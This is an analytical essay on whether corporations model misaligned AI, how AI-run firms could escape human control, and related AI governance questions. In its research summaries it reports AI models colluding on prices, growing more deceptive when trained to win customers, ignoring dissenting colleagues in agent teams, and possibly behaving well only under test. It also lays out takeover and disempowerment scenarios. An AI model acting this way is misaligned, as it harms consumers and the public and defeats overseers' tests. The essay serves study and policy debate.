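The record on liability fits neither theory well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue any large developer. Transformer reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis said Brockman agreed with her bill to give AI companies immunity from civil claims in certain cases. A developer that wanted only to restrain a race would not need immunity if its rivals faced the same lawsuits, and one that wanted only to exclude rivals would not want them to have immunity too. A simpler explanation is that companies prefer not to pay for accidents.

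The same explanation fits much of the campaign for pre-emption. California's law already covers the leading American developers, so restraining one another does not require Congress to remove it. They may reasonably object to preparing slightly different reports for several states, but a federal law could set a common format and still let states demand more.

Anthropic's record fits the restraint theory best. It supported SB 53 when no other major developer would, and Amodei has asked for compulsory waiting periods that would delay his own company's models. But Anthropic was in the lead when it asked, and a rule that slows everyone down harms the leader least. OpenAI's support for a power to block releases is also hard to explain as an attempt to save money, since the government might have used that power on OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI risked little by supporting a bill that had no published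 text and, according to NDTV Profit, only a slim chance of passing that year.

Developers' responses to Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act could help show which of these motives is stronger. This version would set a national standard while leaving stricter state laws in place. A developer that mainly wants its rivals restrained should be willing to support it, whereas one that mainly wants relief from state laws should lobby to restore the old version.

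## Is a corporation a good model of a misaligned AI?

Lawmakers who regulate AI developers are trying to make powerful organisations serve the public, and the developers have a similar problem with their AI systems. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want "alignment". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who considers it "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Some writers go further and describe the corporation as a misaligned AI that people built long ago.

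### Corporations as "slow AIs"

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, and that large ones are distinct from even their most powerful members. His example was Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Kuipers accepted that Jobs had lost a political struggle among managers, but he compared the managers to brain cells, whose competing signals together produce one person's decision.

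Corporations also have some advantages over people. They need never die, so their wealth can grow for longer. At 5% a year, a sum becomes about 130 times as large in a century. Competition favours companies that act as if they wanted to survive, whereas engineers could build a robot without that drive. Large companies can also influence the voters who elect lawmakers. Kuipers feared that people might end up like dairy cows, safe from extinction but controlled by something else, though he did not think this was inevitable.

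The science fiction writer Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a talk in December 2017, according to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017). Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, made a similar argument that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that people had already built such machines in the form of corporations, which pursue a goal without ever asking whether it is worth pursuing.

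The people who run a corporation often don't correct its goal. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, attributes this to the practice of paying executives and directors partly in stock options, which gives them the same goal as the company they are supposed to restrain. His examples include Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they had planned for doctors.

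A corporation can cause harm in the same way that many researchers expect a misaligned AI system to. People create it and give it a goal that roughly matches what they want. It becomes better at pursuing the goal than they are at correcting it, and it uses its power to resist correction. This can happen even if the corporation is neither conscious nor wicked.

O'Reilly exaggerates when he writes that companies have an overriding command to increase profit. The law requires much less, as Kuipers pointed out, and many firms fail to take even easy profits. But Purdue did not have to maximise profit perfectly to do a great deal of damage.

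People who accept the comparison draw different conclusions from it. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and that corporations deserved more attention. Others find the comparison comforting, partly because corporations have helped make people much richer. O'Reilly wants to apply lessons from the failures of corporate governance by requiring developers to register powerful AI models and disclose how they manage them, much as public companies disclose their finances. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know which features of corporations a misaligned AI would share.

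### What depends on human minds

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the most detailed case against the comparison. A corporation is superhuman only at work that people can divide, while a superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its best player. Similarly, Garry Kasparov beat a huge team of people at chess over the internet.

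Business strategy seems to resemble Go more than aircraft design. Suppose people's ideas for a strategy score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten people's ideas will score about 123 on average, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a thousand about 149. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. A real firm would do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognise the best one. When the AI system AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a move that looked like a mistake to expert commentators but helped it to win. A committee of human players would probably have rejected that move.

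A firm that runs a thousand copies of an AI system only partly escapes this limit. The copies may think even more alike than colleagues do, so asking all of them might add little. But if the system is good enough, their best idea could be one that no human would have had. The firm would still reject such an idea if its managers could not see its point, unless they had stopped checking the system's ideas.

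A thousand clerks can add up a long list of numbers much faster than one clerk, but extra staff don't help when each step depends on the result of the last. So a company cannot react faster than the people whose decisions it is waiting for, and this slowness helps governments keep up with it.

AI systems remove some of the delay in a firm's decisions. Suppose a decision takes ten days of analysis and two days for a manager to approve. If AI systems do the analysis a hundred times faster, the total falls from 12 days to 2.1, which is less than six times as fast. Almost all of the remaining time is the manager's review, so the firm would have to shorten that review to get much faster. The better its AI systems became, the more the firm would gain by dropping human approval.

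Corporations can reorganise departments and hire cleverer people, but they cannot change how their employees' brains work. According to Arbital, most show little interest even in modest improvements to their reasoning, such as letting staff bet on whether a product will ship on time. Such bets can produce good forecasts, but the forecasts may embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system that could improve its own algorithms might gain much more than a corporation can, and each improvement might make the next one easier.

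This difference is already smaller for AI developers than for other firms. A brewery that relies on AI systems can replace every copy with a better version overnight, but it has to wait for someone else to build it. A developer can use its current systems to help develop the next ones, though it still needs chips, electricity and, for now, people to direct the research.

### Staff who refuse

The most reassuring difference between a corporation and a misaligned AI is that a corporation's staff have lives and consciences of their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that is told to make paperclips and eventually treats humanity as an obstacle. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. Managers also fear being punished themselves. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive killed,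 but the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison.

This protects the public from crimes that would horrify or endanger the staff, but much less from ordinary harm, such as the pollution that DuPont's employees hid from the regulator.

Replacing staff with copies of one AI system could weaken the protection further. Suppose 20 people have to know about a crime, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If 20 copies of an AI system did the same work and always made the same choice, the chance would be only 10%. Real employees' choices are not independent, since they share a boss and a fear of losing their jobs, and real AI systems do not always act alike. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but others did not.

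A developer could also train its system to refuse serious crimes more reliably than people do. Every copy would then refuse, and a firm that used the system would be safer than one with human staff. But one flaw in the training, or one successful attempt to get round it, would affect every copy at once.

### Instructions with gaps

Some of what economists know about firms applies to AI because it does not depend on the agent being human. For example, nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what someone should do in every possible situation. Thirty yes-or-no questions about the circumstances have more than a billion combinations of answers, and people cannot foresee all the questions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that AI developers face the same difficulty, because aligning a system completely would require them to define the right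 reward (the score used in training) for every possible input and output.

Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because laws and customs fill the gaps. A company's contract with a driver may pay her per parcel and not mention children playing in the road. She brakes for them anyway, and no court would accept that the contract allowed her not to. An AI system that learned to drive only by maximising deliveries would have no reason to brake for them except to avoid delays.

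An AI system would be safer if it could fill gaps in its instructions as people do, by working out what the surrounding laws and customs imply. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about both, so lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle than it once was. But a system can predict how a court would rule without giving that any weight in its decisions, much as DuPont's executives kept using C8 even though the company's lawyers wanted to stop.

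Anthropic has tried to give its models something like judgement as well as rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes the 79-page "constitution" that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, which is neither terms of service nor a list of banned outputs. It leaves decisions to the model, much as a corporate charter leaves most decisions to the directors. In both cases, the people who write the document have to trust the judgement of the model or the directors.

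### Measures that replace goals

Someone who cannot specify or observe what she wants may reward something she can measure instead. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a small bonus for sales was enough to end an employee's search for dangerous faults. Developers who train an AI system on an imperfect score can have the same problem. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable AI agents often scored higher than less capable ones but did worse at the real task. Skilful bidding likewise made the Texas electricity market less efficient.

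Corporations and AI systems come to pursue the wrong thing in different ways. A bonus changes what an employee does but leaves her other concerns in place, so she may still report a fault that frightens her. Training shapes an AI system's goals themselves, and the system may not have any other concerns.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) think this contrast is easy to exaggerate. Managers try to inspire their staff as well as pay them, and parents try to teach their children good values. Programmers often have to work around systems they cannot fully redesign. They divide alignment into three steps that apply to both kinds of agent. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into suitable actions. The second step fails when a man who knows exactly what he wants tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his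 boss instead of his brother Jonathan.

### Serving the operator or serving society

An AI system can do exactly what the person or organisation running it wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish direct alignment, where a system's goals are consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

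Their example is a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network and also makes politics more polarised. If the operator is dismayed by the polarisation, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he knows about the polarisation and does not mind, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed. The software and its effects could be identical in both cases.

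A socially aligned AI system can still harm some people. A company that improves its AI system may take customers from a rival, and most societies allow this because competition benefits consumers. Society also can't always decide what it wants, because majority votes can contradict each other. As with the three directors, most voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially aligned if it respects the preferences that people broadly share, such as not wanting AI to cause human extinction.

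The distinction shows why better technical control over AI would solve only part of the problem. A perfectly obedient AI system would have helped DuPont's managers keep polluting the Ohio River. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the corporations that own them.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It gave language models a simplified company task in which they judged one document at a time. A single sentence making profitability the main objective made the models more permissive in borderline cases, even though it didn't tell them to ignore risk. Even a request for "sound business judgment" had some effect. The paper regards this as misalignment rather than obedience, because companies would not endorse an assistant that dismisses safety warnings. That is true of some companies, but others might be content not to hear the warnings,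 and then the models would be misaligned with society rather than with the company.

A developer could build a system with limits that its customers cannot remove, but the developer has commercial interests too. Abiri doubts that corporate ethics can survive pressure for quarterly earnings. Sam Altman said in 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that OpenAI would do it only as a last resort, but in January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. This shows how quickly a company can drop a principle that only the company enforces, although it does not show that OpenAI would abandon a safety rule.

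Governments can put rules on the operator, on the AI system or on both. Rules on the operator are enough if the operator obeys them and the system does what the operator wants. Korinek and Balwit argue that if either condition fails, society needs rules that apply directly to AI systems. Such rules may be easier to enforce than rules for human staff. A regulator can run thousands of made-up loan applications through an algorithm to look for bias, which it could hardly do with every loan officer at a bank. But a system that recognised the test could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

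### Who answers for the harm?

AI systems can meet the same three conditions for agency as organised groups, so List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He uses the parallel to argue that an AI system could leave the same kind of responsibility gap as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, if its makers, owners and operators had all been careful and it still did something terrible that nobody foresaw.

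List applies the same test of responsibility to the people behind an AI system as to the members of a company. Its operators, owners and designers may therefore not bear all the responsibility for what it does, just as parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can itself be held responsible or a legal representative accepts full responsibility for it. To be held responsible, a system must be able to judge right from wrong, have the information it needs and control its choices. Money or insurance would have to back the arrangement. Without these requirements, people could escape liability by handing risky decisions to a machine.

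A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both conditions. Human doctors often misdiagnose patients, so patients would suffer if regulators banned a more accurate system because it could not reason about morality. Making the system's owner pay for every accident would also be unfair, since the argument assumes that no person is fully to blame.

The reply also questions the parallel with companies. A company consists of its members, and some of them have agreed to answer for it. An AI system has no such members, and its programmers may have no control over how it changes after they sell it. If a company accepts liability for the system, that is just ordinary corporate responsibility. List himself concedes that people make up a group but usually only cause an AI system to exist.

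The reply is right that the parallel does not settle who should pay. But its objection about unfairness is weaker when the payer is a company that chose to sell the system, profits from it and can buy insurance. The reply recommends no-fault insurance, which would compensate victims without blaming anyone. This could make developers less careful unless the riskier ones paid higher premiums. Neither approach would help much after a catastrophe that cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

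*How to Count AIs* (2026) extends the parallel by proposing a corporate form for AI agents, so that courts could seize a misaligned agent's assets and dissolve it. One worry is that this would help a deceptive system gather resources until it was strong enough to do harm. The paper replies that such a system would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways. Since the law took decades to hold DuPont to account, this is reassuring only if courts would notice an AI's misconduct while they could still act.

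### Analogy as evidence

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised Chiang's essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that corporations and future AI systems might both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he thought it absurd to conclude that fears of AI were mistaken. Stars and fusion power plants work by a similar process, and nobody infers from this that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. Several readers replied that Chiang was attacking capitalism, not arguing that AI was safe. If so, he could be right about corporations whatever happens with AI.

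Corporate history is good evidence against the claim, sometimes made by optimists, that a very intelligent system would avoid serious harm because it would understand human values. DuPont contaminated drinking water even though everyone there understood that people do not want poison in it. The history also supports the claim that agents exploit gaps in rules and poor measures, because the explanation applies to any agent that pursues what it is rewarded for, and experiments on AI systems have found the same thing.

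A corporation is a poor guide to how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Corporations have not killed everyone, but they have always needed living employees, customers and suppliers. They have also faced governments and rivals whose staff were as clever as their own and thought at the same speed. A superintelligence might need none of these people and could outpace all of them, so the fact that humanity has survived corporations is little reason to expect it to survive AI. Purdue's conduct also doesn't make it likely that an AI system would try to seize power, since the company's managers had human motives that the system might lack.

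The past behaviour of companies is a better guide to a firm that uses AI systems as tools than to one that relies on them for most of its decisions. Even if the second firm kept its name, charter and shareholders, it might have fewer people who could refuse or delay an order.

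## What changes when AI systems take over a firm's decisions?

Companies have let software make some of their decisions for years, and pricing is an early example. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research which found that the share of pricing jobs that were AI-related had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

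Job figures measure what firms hire people to do, so they leave out decisions that firms hand to software, such as setting prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Even these would be hard to interpret. If a manager receives 500 recommendations from an AI system in a month and rejects three, she has officially made all 500 decisions, but the system may have determined nearly all of them. Her employer could test whether she still has control by adding a few bad recommendations and checking whether she rejects them.

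AI developers can also hand over parts of their own research to AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical company that makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does research and runs them at 100 times human speed. If the copies never had to wait for chips or experiments, they would do a million years of a human researcher's work in a year. Each of 1,000 supervisors would then have a thousand years of work to check every year, so they could check only samples or rely on other AI systems.

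### The production web

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy in which autonomous corporations have outcompeted every human institution. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories of human extinction that no single person or AI system causes. In *TASRA* (2023), a later survey of large-scale risks from AI, the story of the "production web" runs roughly as follows:

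1. Companies that automate their management can decide faster and more cheaply, so their rivals must do the same or close.
2. The automated companies trade with one another until, between them, they can make everything they need without any outside supplier.
3. They sell people cheap and impressive products. Auditors learn little about how, because the companies keep few records that a human can follow.
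4. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' goals threaten human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

The story needs a reason why the companies would stop serving their owners. An automated steelmaker could be highly efficient and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who would spend them on food and houses. If its AI chief executive shared the shareholders' goals, it would warn the board that the industry was using up the drinking water. A critic can therefore argue that ordinary misalignment causes the disaster in the story, and that developers who solved misalignment would prevent it.

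However, boards might give up control deliberately. In one hypothetical case, an AI chief executive asks its board to review its plans every week. The reviews keep the company close to what the directors want, but they slow it down, and rivals without reviews take its customers. So the board tells the system to stop asking, and it obeys. Every board might prefer that all companies kept the reviews, but a company that kept them while its rivals did not would lose customers. A law requiring reviews might solve this problem, but more obedient AI would not.

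The pressure on boards depends on how far a company would fall behind its competitors by continuing to serve people. Paying dividends would set it back only slightly. A company that earns 10% a year and reinvests everything grows by 10%, while one that pays out a tenth of its profits grows by 9%. If they start at the same size, the first will be only about two and a half times as large after a century. Human review could set a company back far more, because it would take up most of the time needed for a decision once AI systems do the analysis. The production web is therefore more convincing as a story about companies escaping supervision than about companies that can't afford to pay their owners, although an unsupervised company might eventually stop paying them too.

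### What firms need people for

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that firms need people as workers and customers. About 60% of America's national income goes to labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. This gives people power over firms, which they sometimes use on purpose, by striking or boycotting, but mostly use without noticing. A brewery, for example, has to make beer that people want to buy and pay enough to attract staff.

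If AI systems could do nearly all the work, a strike would no longer stop production, and an industry that decent people refused to work in could easily use competent AI systems instead. Households would also lose wages, their main source of income. Firms would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to supply other automated firms.

Competition is only one of the pressures towards this outcome. Employers must pay people at least the minimum wage, make social security contributions for them and follow safety rules, while few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate. An accounting firm that stops hiring juniors this year may have nobody in ten years with enough experience to tell whether its AI system's audits are any good.

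Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Early prosperity would not be a reliable sign of safety. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

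*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI systems remained poor at some essential jobs, the people who did those jobs could demand high wages and would keep their bargaining power.

People also have sources of influence besides their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have secure incomes and considerable political power because they own property and vote. Everyone might live like this if governments taxed automated firms and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them productive and reasonably content, but one that pays its citizens' incomes from taxes on AI companies may care less about what they think, as has happened in some countries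 that depend on oil revenue. Retired people have never been in this position, because the states that pay them still need everyone else's work.

AI systems could also make it easier for people to control firms. The driver who could not tell whether she needed new brake discs could photograph the old ones and ask an AI system that had nothing to gain from the repair. Similarly, shareholders could have AI systems read every contract a company signed and report anything that harmed their interests. This would reduce the principal–agent problem in both human-run and AI-run firms, but only if the shareholders' system was independent of the company's managers and did not miss the same problems as the systems it was checking. It would also benefit shareholders more than people who have only their wages.

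Kulveit and colleagues argue persuasively that firms' need for workers protects people in ways that nobody designed and few notice. Their claim that votes and property could not replace this protection is less convincing, though they are right that no country has yet had to rely on them alone.

### Selection among automated firms

Alchian argued that markets select the firms that happen to suit market conditions, and Hendrycks (2023) makes a similar argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection works on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually do better than altruistic ones. By the same logic, AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may be more likely to persist.

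How quickly ruthless automated firms would come to dominate a market depends on how much faster they grow than careful ones. Suppose the ruthless firms start with 1% of the market and grow by 8% a year, while the careful ones grow by 5%. The ruthless firms would need about 163 years to reach half of the market, which leaves plenty of time to change the law. If they grew by 50% a year instead, they would need only about 13 years.

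Selection works better when firms can copy successful traits exactly. The Indian textile plants dropped many of their new practices, partly because managers left. A company with a successful AI manager can run exact copies of it in every branch, so a trait that helps the company grow will not fade when a manager retires. But selection also needs variety. If nearly all firms rent one of three AI models, competition will select mainly among those models, and a few developers will decide which traits to train into them.

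People also do some of the selecting. Farmers bred docile cattle by choosing which animals breed, and customers, investors and courts have a similar influence over firms. If fines cut the ruthless firms' growth from 8% to 4%, the careful firms would gradually take over instead. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most worrying for misconduct that is profitable and hard to detect.

### Can an AI system run a shop?

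The arguments so far assume that AI systems can manage a business well. Researchers have tested this by having them run vending machines, which involves most of the tasks of a larger business on a small scale. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs one simulated machine, finding suppliers, ordering stock and sending a second AI system to do the physical work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied greatly between runs. In its best run, it managed the machine competently. In its shortest run, it failed to get the goods into the machine. A human shopkeeper would probably have looked in the storeroom, but the model searched for a support team that did not exist and emailed imaginary executives to warn that the business was about to collapse. It later sent a formal notice that the business was closing, and when the simulation continued, it sent an emergency message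 complaining of "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

Newer AI agents still find this kind of work difficult. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests them on a network of machines that share a warehouse. Goods earn nothing until somebody puts them in a machine, and each restocking visit costs money, so the agent has to plan ahead. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for managing stock. An owner automating such a business would have done better with the program than with most of the agents, so competition gives her little reason yet to hand everything over to an AI agent. The pressure in the production web begins only when AI managers outperform the alternatives.

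### Prices without an agreement

Setting a price is a narrower job, and language models already do it profitably. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices for competing firms. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. The researchers told each model to maximise long-term profit. They did not explain how demand worked, reveal that the rival was also software, or mention collusion. The models could communicate only through their prices.

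The models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. If Alder and Birch, the two chatbot companies, did the same and charged $33 a month instead of $24, they would lose a quarter of their 72,000 subscriptions, and the remaining customers would pay 37.5% more.

Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the firms' profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily tell a model to focus on long-term profit without knowing it would have this effect.

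Fish and colleagues also tested why the models kept prices high. They stopped the simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed it. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. The models also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several periods, as firms do in standard theories of collusion. In the August 2026 version of the study, Fish and colleagues report similar results with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

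Language models may also collude by choosing what to sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AI agents running firms decided how much of each of several products to make, and they divided the market between them, much as two breweries might if one made only ale and the other only lager.

Antitrust law can punish an agreement between firms more easily than it can punish two firms whose software has separately learned to avoid a price war. Regulators may still hold companies responsible for understanding their tools. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A regulator could also demand the instructions a firm gave its pricing model, but these might contain only an ordinary request for long-term profit.

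The research on pricing jobs also offers some evidence from real markets, where firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups, the gap between price and cost, faster than other firms. That fits the experiments, but the software may have helped those firms judge what customers would pay, without any collusion.

### Training models to win customers

Firms may also train AI systems on whether customers respond. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences and compared the models' gains with the changes in their messages.

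| Setting | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to be truthful. The models were in a similar position to the New York garages, which gained customers by passing dirty cars. But these are relative increases, so disinformation could still be rare after a rise of 188.6% if there was little to begin with. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers often warn their friends about a seller who has misled them, but the simulated ones could not.

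### Teams of AI agents

A firm that automated its management would probably use many AI agents with different jobs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with a single AI agent built on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers gave teams of AI agents ten consulting tasks based on conduct for which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits and market share, an aim that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The agents in each team played managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. There were also two programming tasks, one to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views, and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for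 sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on average than single AI agents at the business goal but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale based on principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and received top marks for refusing, but the gap was still 2.3 points without refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

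After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested two causes. When a manager divided up a task, it often left the ethical problem out of the instructions, so an AI agent told to forecast revenue did only that. When some members of a team objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one attempt at the news task, an AI agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

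NASA and its contractor had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when nobody put together what different people knew. The experiment also weakens the hope that a firm with many AI agents will be safe because at least one of them will object. An objection helps only if the other agents have to respond to it, or if the objector can go to someone outside the firm.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, removed most of the problem in the consulting and sepsis tasks but none of it in the news task. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single AI agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

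| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

OpenAI's models showed no consistent ethical gap between working alone and working in teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini often could not send emails in the right format. So teams of AI agents do not necessarily behave worse than their members, but a developer cannot test one copy of a model and assume that a company run by fifty copies will behave the same way.

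Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, so their results cannot show how often real firms face such conflicts. None of the experiments, from vending machines to consulting, included a court, a journalist or a new competitor attracted by high prices, any of which might have changed which choices were profitable. AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Simulations are much better for finding causes, because researchers can change one sentence of the prompt and rerun the same week, which is impossible with a real company.

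### A-corps

If an AI system did serious harm while running a business, a court would first have to work out which system was responsible. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet, and he agrees. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and one of these systems connects his house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AI agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one approved the connection.

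The paper's solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". People would own it and put their names on a public register, but AI systems would run it. It would be a legal person like any other corporation, but it could act only by using a digital key. An AI manager with the main key could give other AI agents limited permissions, allowing one to spend up to $100, for example, and another only to read a router's settings. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, so it could not escape liability by blaming a rogue copy of an AI.

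Investigators could use the keys and the register to find a human owner. The paper also proposes that courts influence AI systems directly, which requires each A-corp to have stable goals that a penalty can frustrate. It predicts that A-corps will organize themselves to meet this requirement, because almost any goal requires money and computing power, and an AI manager that shares its key carelessly may lose both.

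A user might tell one copy of a model to book a flight to Istanbul and another copy to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the main key and shares it, the Copenhagen copy may spend the money on the wrong flight. It would be safer to let the Copenhagen copy only book a taxi to the airport at first, and to give it wider permissions once it has proved reliable.

Managers will sometimes trust the wrong systems, and the paper relies on selection to deal with these mistakes. An A-corp whose managers pursue conflicting goals will waste its money until it can no longer pay for the computing power they run on. The A-corps that survive should be those with coherent goals. A court that fined one of them would then set back the goals of the systems in charge, giving them a reason to take precautions next time.

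This could go wrong in several ways. Coherent goals aren't necessarily good, and selection would remove wasteful A-corps more reliably than those that harm outsiders without getting caught. Some AI agents may also have no stake in the A-corp's future. For example, a copy that exists only to finish a task by noon loses nothing if a court takes the A-corp's money next year, so the managers would have to supervise it closely. Finally, selection works by letting many A-corps fail, so it doesn't help if a single failure is catastrophic.

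The paper concedes that human owners could also weaken the incentive by taking out all the profits, which would leave the AI managers with little to protect. It suggests that owners might do better by letting the AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But this would give AI systems more control over resources, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In response, the paper says governments could tax A-corps and ban AI from critical industries. This assumes that governments will still do what voters want.

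Not everyone would use A-corps voluntarily, either. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer would prefer to avoid such checks. The paper therefore proposes that the law require A-corps for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to verify them. The register and the keys seem the most promising part of the plan, since they would help to trace harm to a person even if selection never gave any A-corp stable goals.

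### Groups with human and AI members

For now, a firm that uses AI to make decisions usually has people making them too. Philosophers have begun to ask whether AI systems could be members of a group agent alongside humans, and how their presence would affect the group's obligations. This was one of two themes at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's July 2025 workshop in Oxford. The workshop opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

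Theories of group agency suggest different answers to whether an AI system can be a member of a firm, though the firm might behave the same way whichever answer is right. On French's theory, an AI system would apparently need only a place in the company's decision structure, such as the power to approve a budget. Ludwig's account is more demanding, because the holder of a position performs its function partly through intentional acts, and people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. On Pettit's view, employees commit themselves to standing by what the company's spokespeople say, so a system that could not make such a commitment would not be a member.

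An AI system can determine what a group does, whether or not it counts as a member. Suppose Anna, Bashir and Clara, the three directors in the voting puzzle, let an AI system judge both the model's tests and the controls on its use, and then vote in line with its answers. The directors still cast every vote, but the system's answers determine the result. If the system mistakenly approves the controls, all three will vote for a release that Bashir would have opposed if he had read the reports himself.

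This also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. List's test depends partly on what people knowingly authorised, and directors who could not have understood the AI system's reasoning knew less about what they were authorising than directors who had read the reports. They would still be responsible for choosing to rely on a system whose reasoning they could not check, and more so if they had a practical way to test its answers, such as by having engineers examine a few of the controls by hand, and did not use it.
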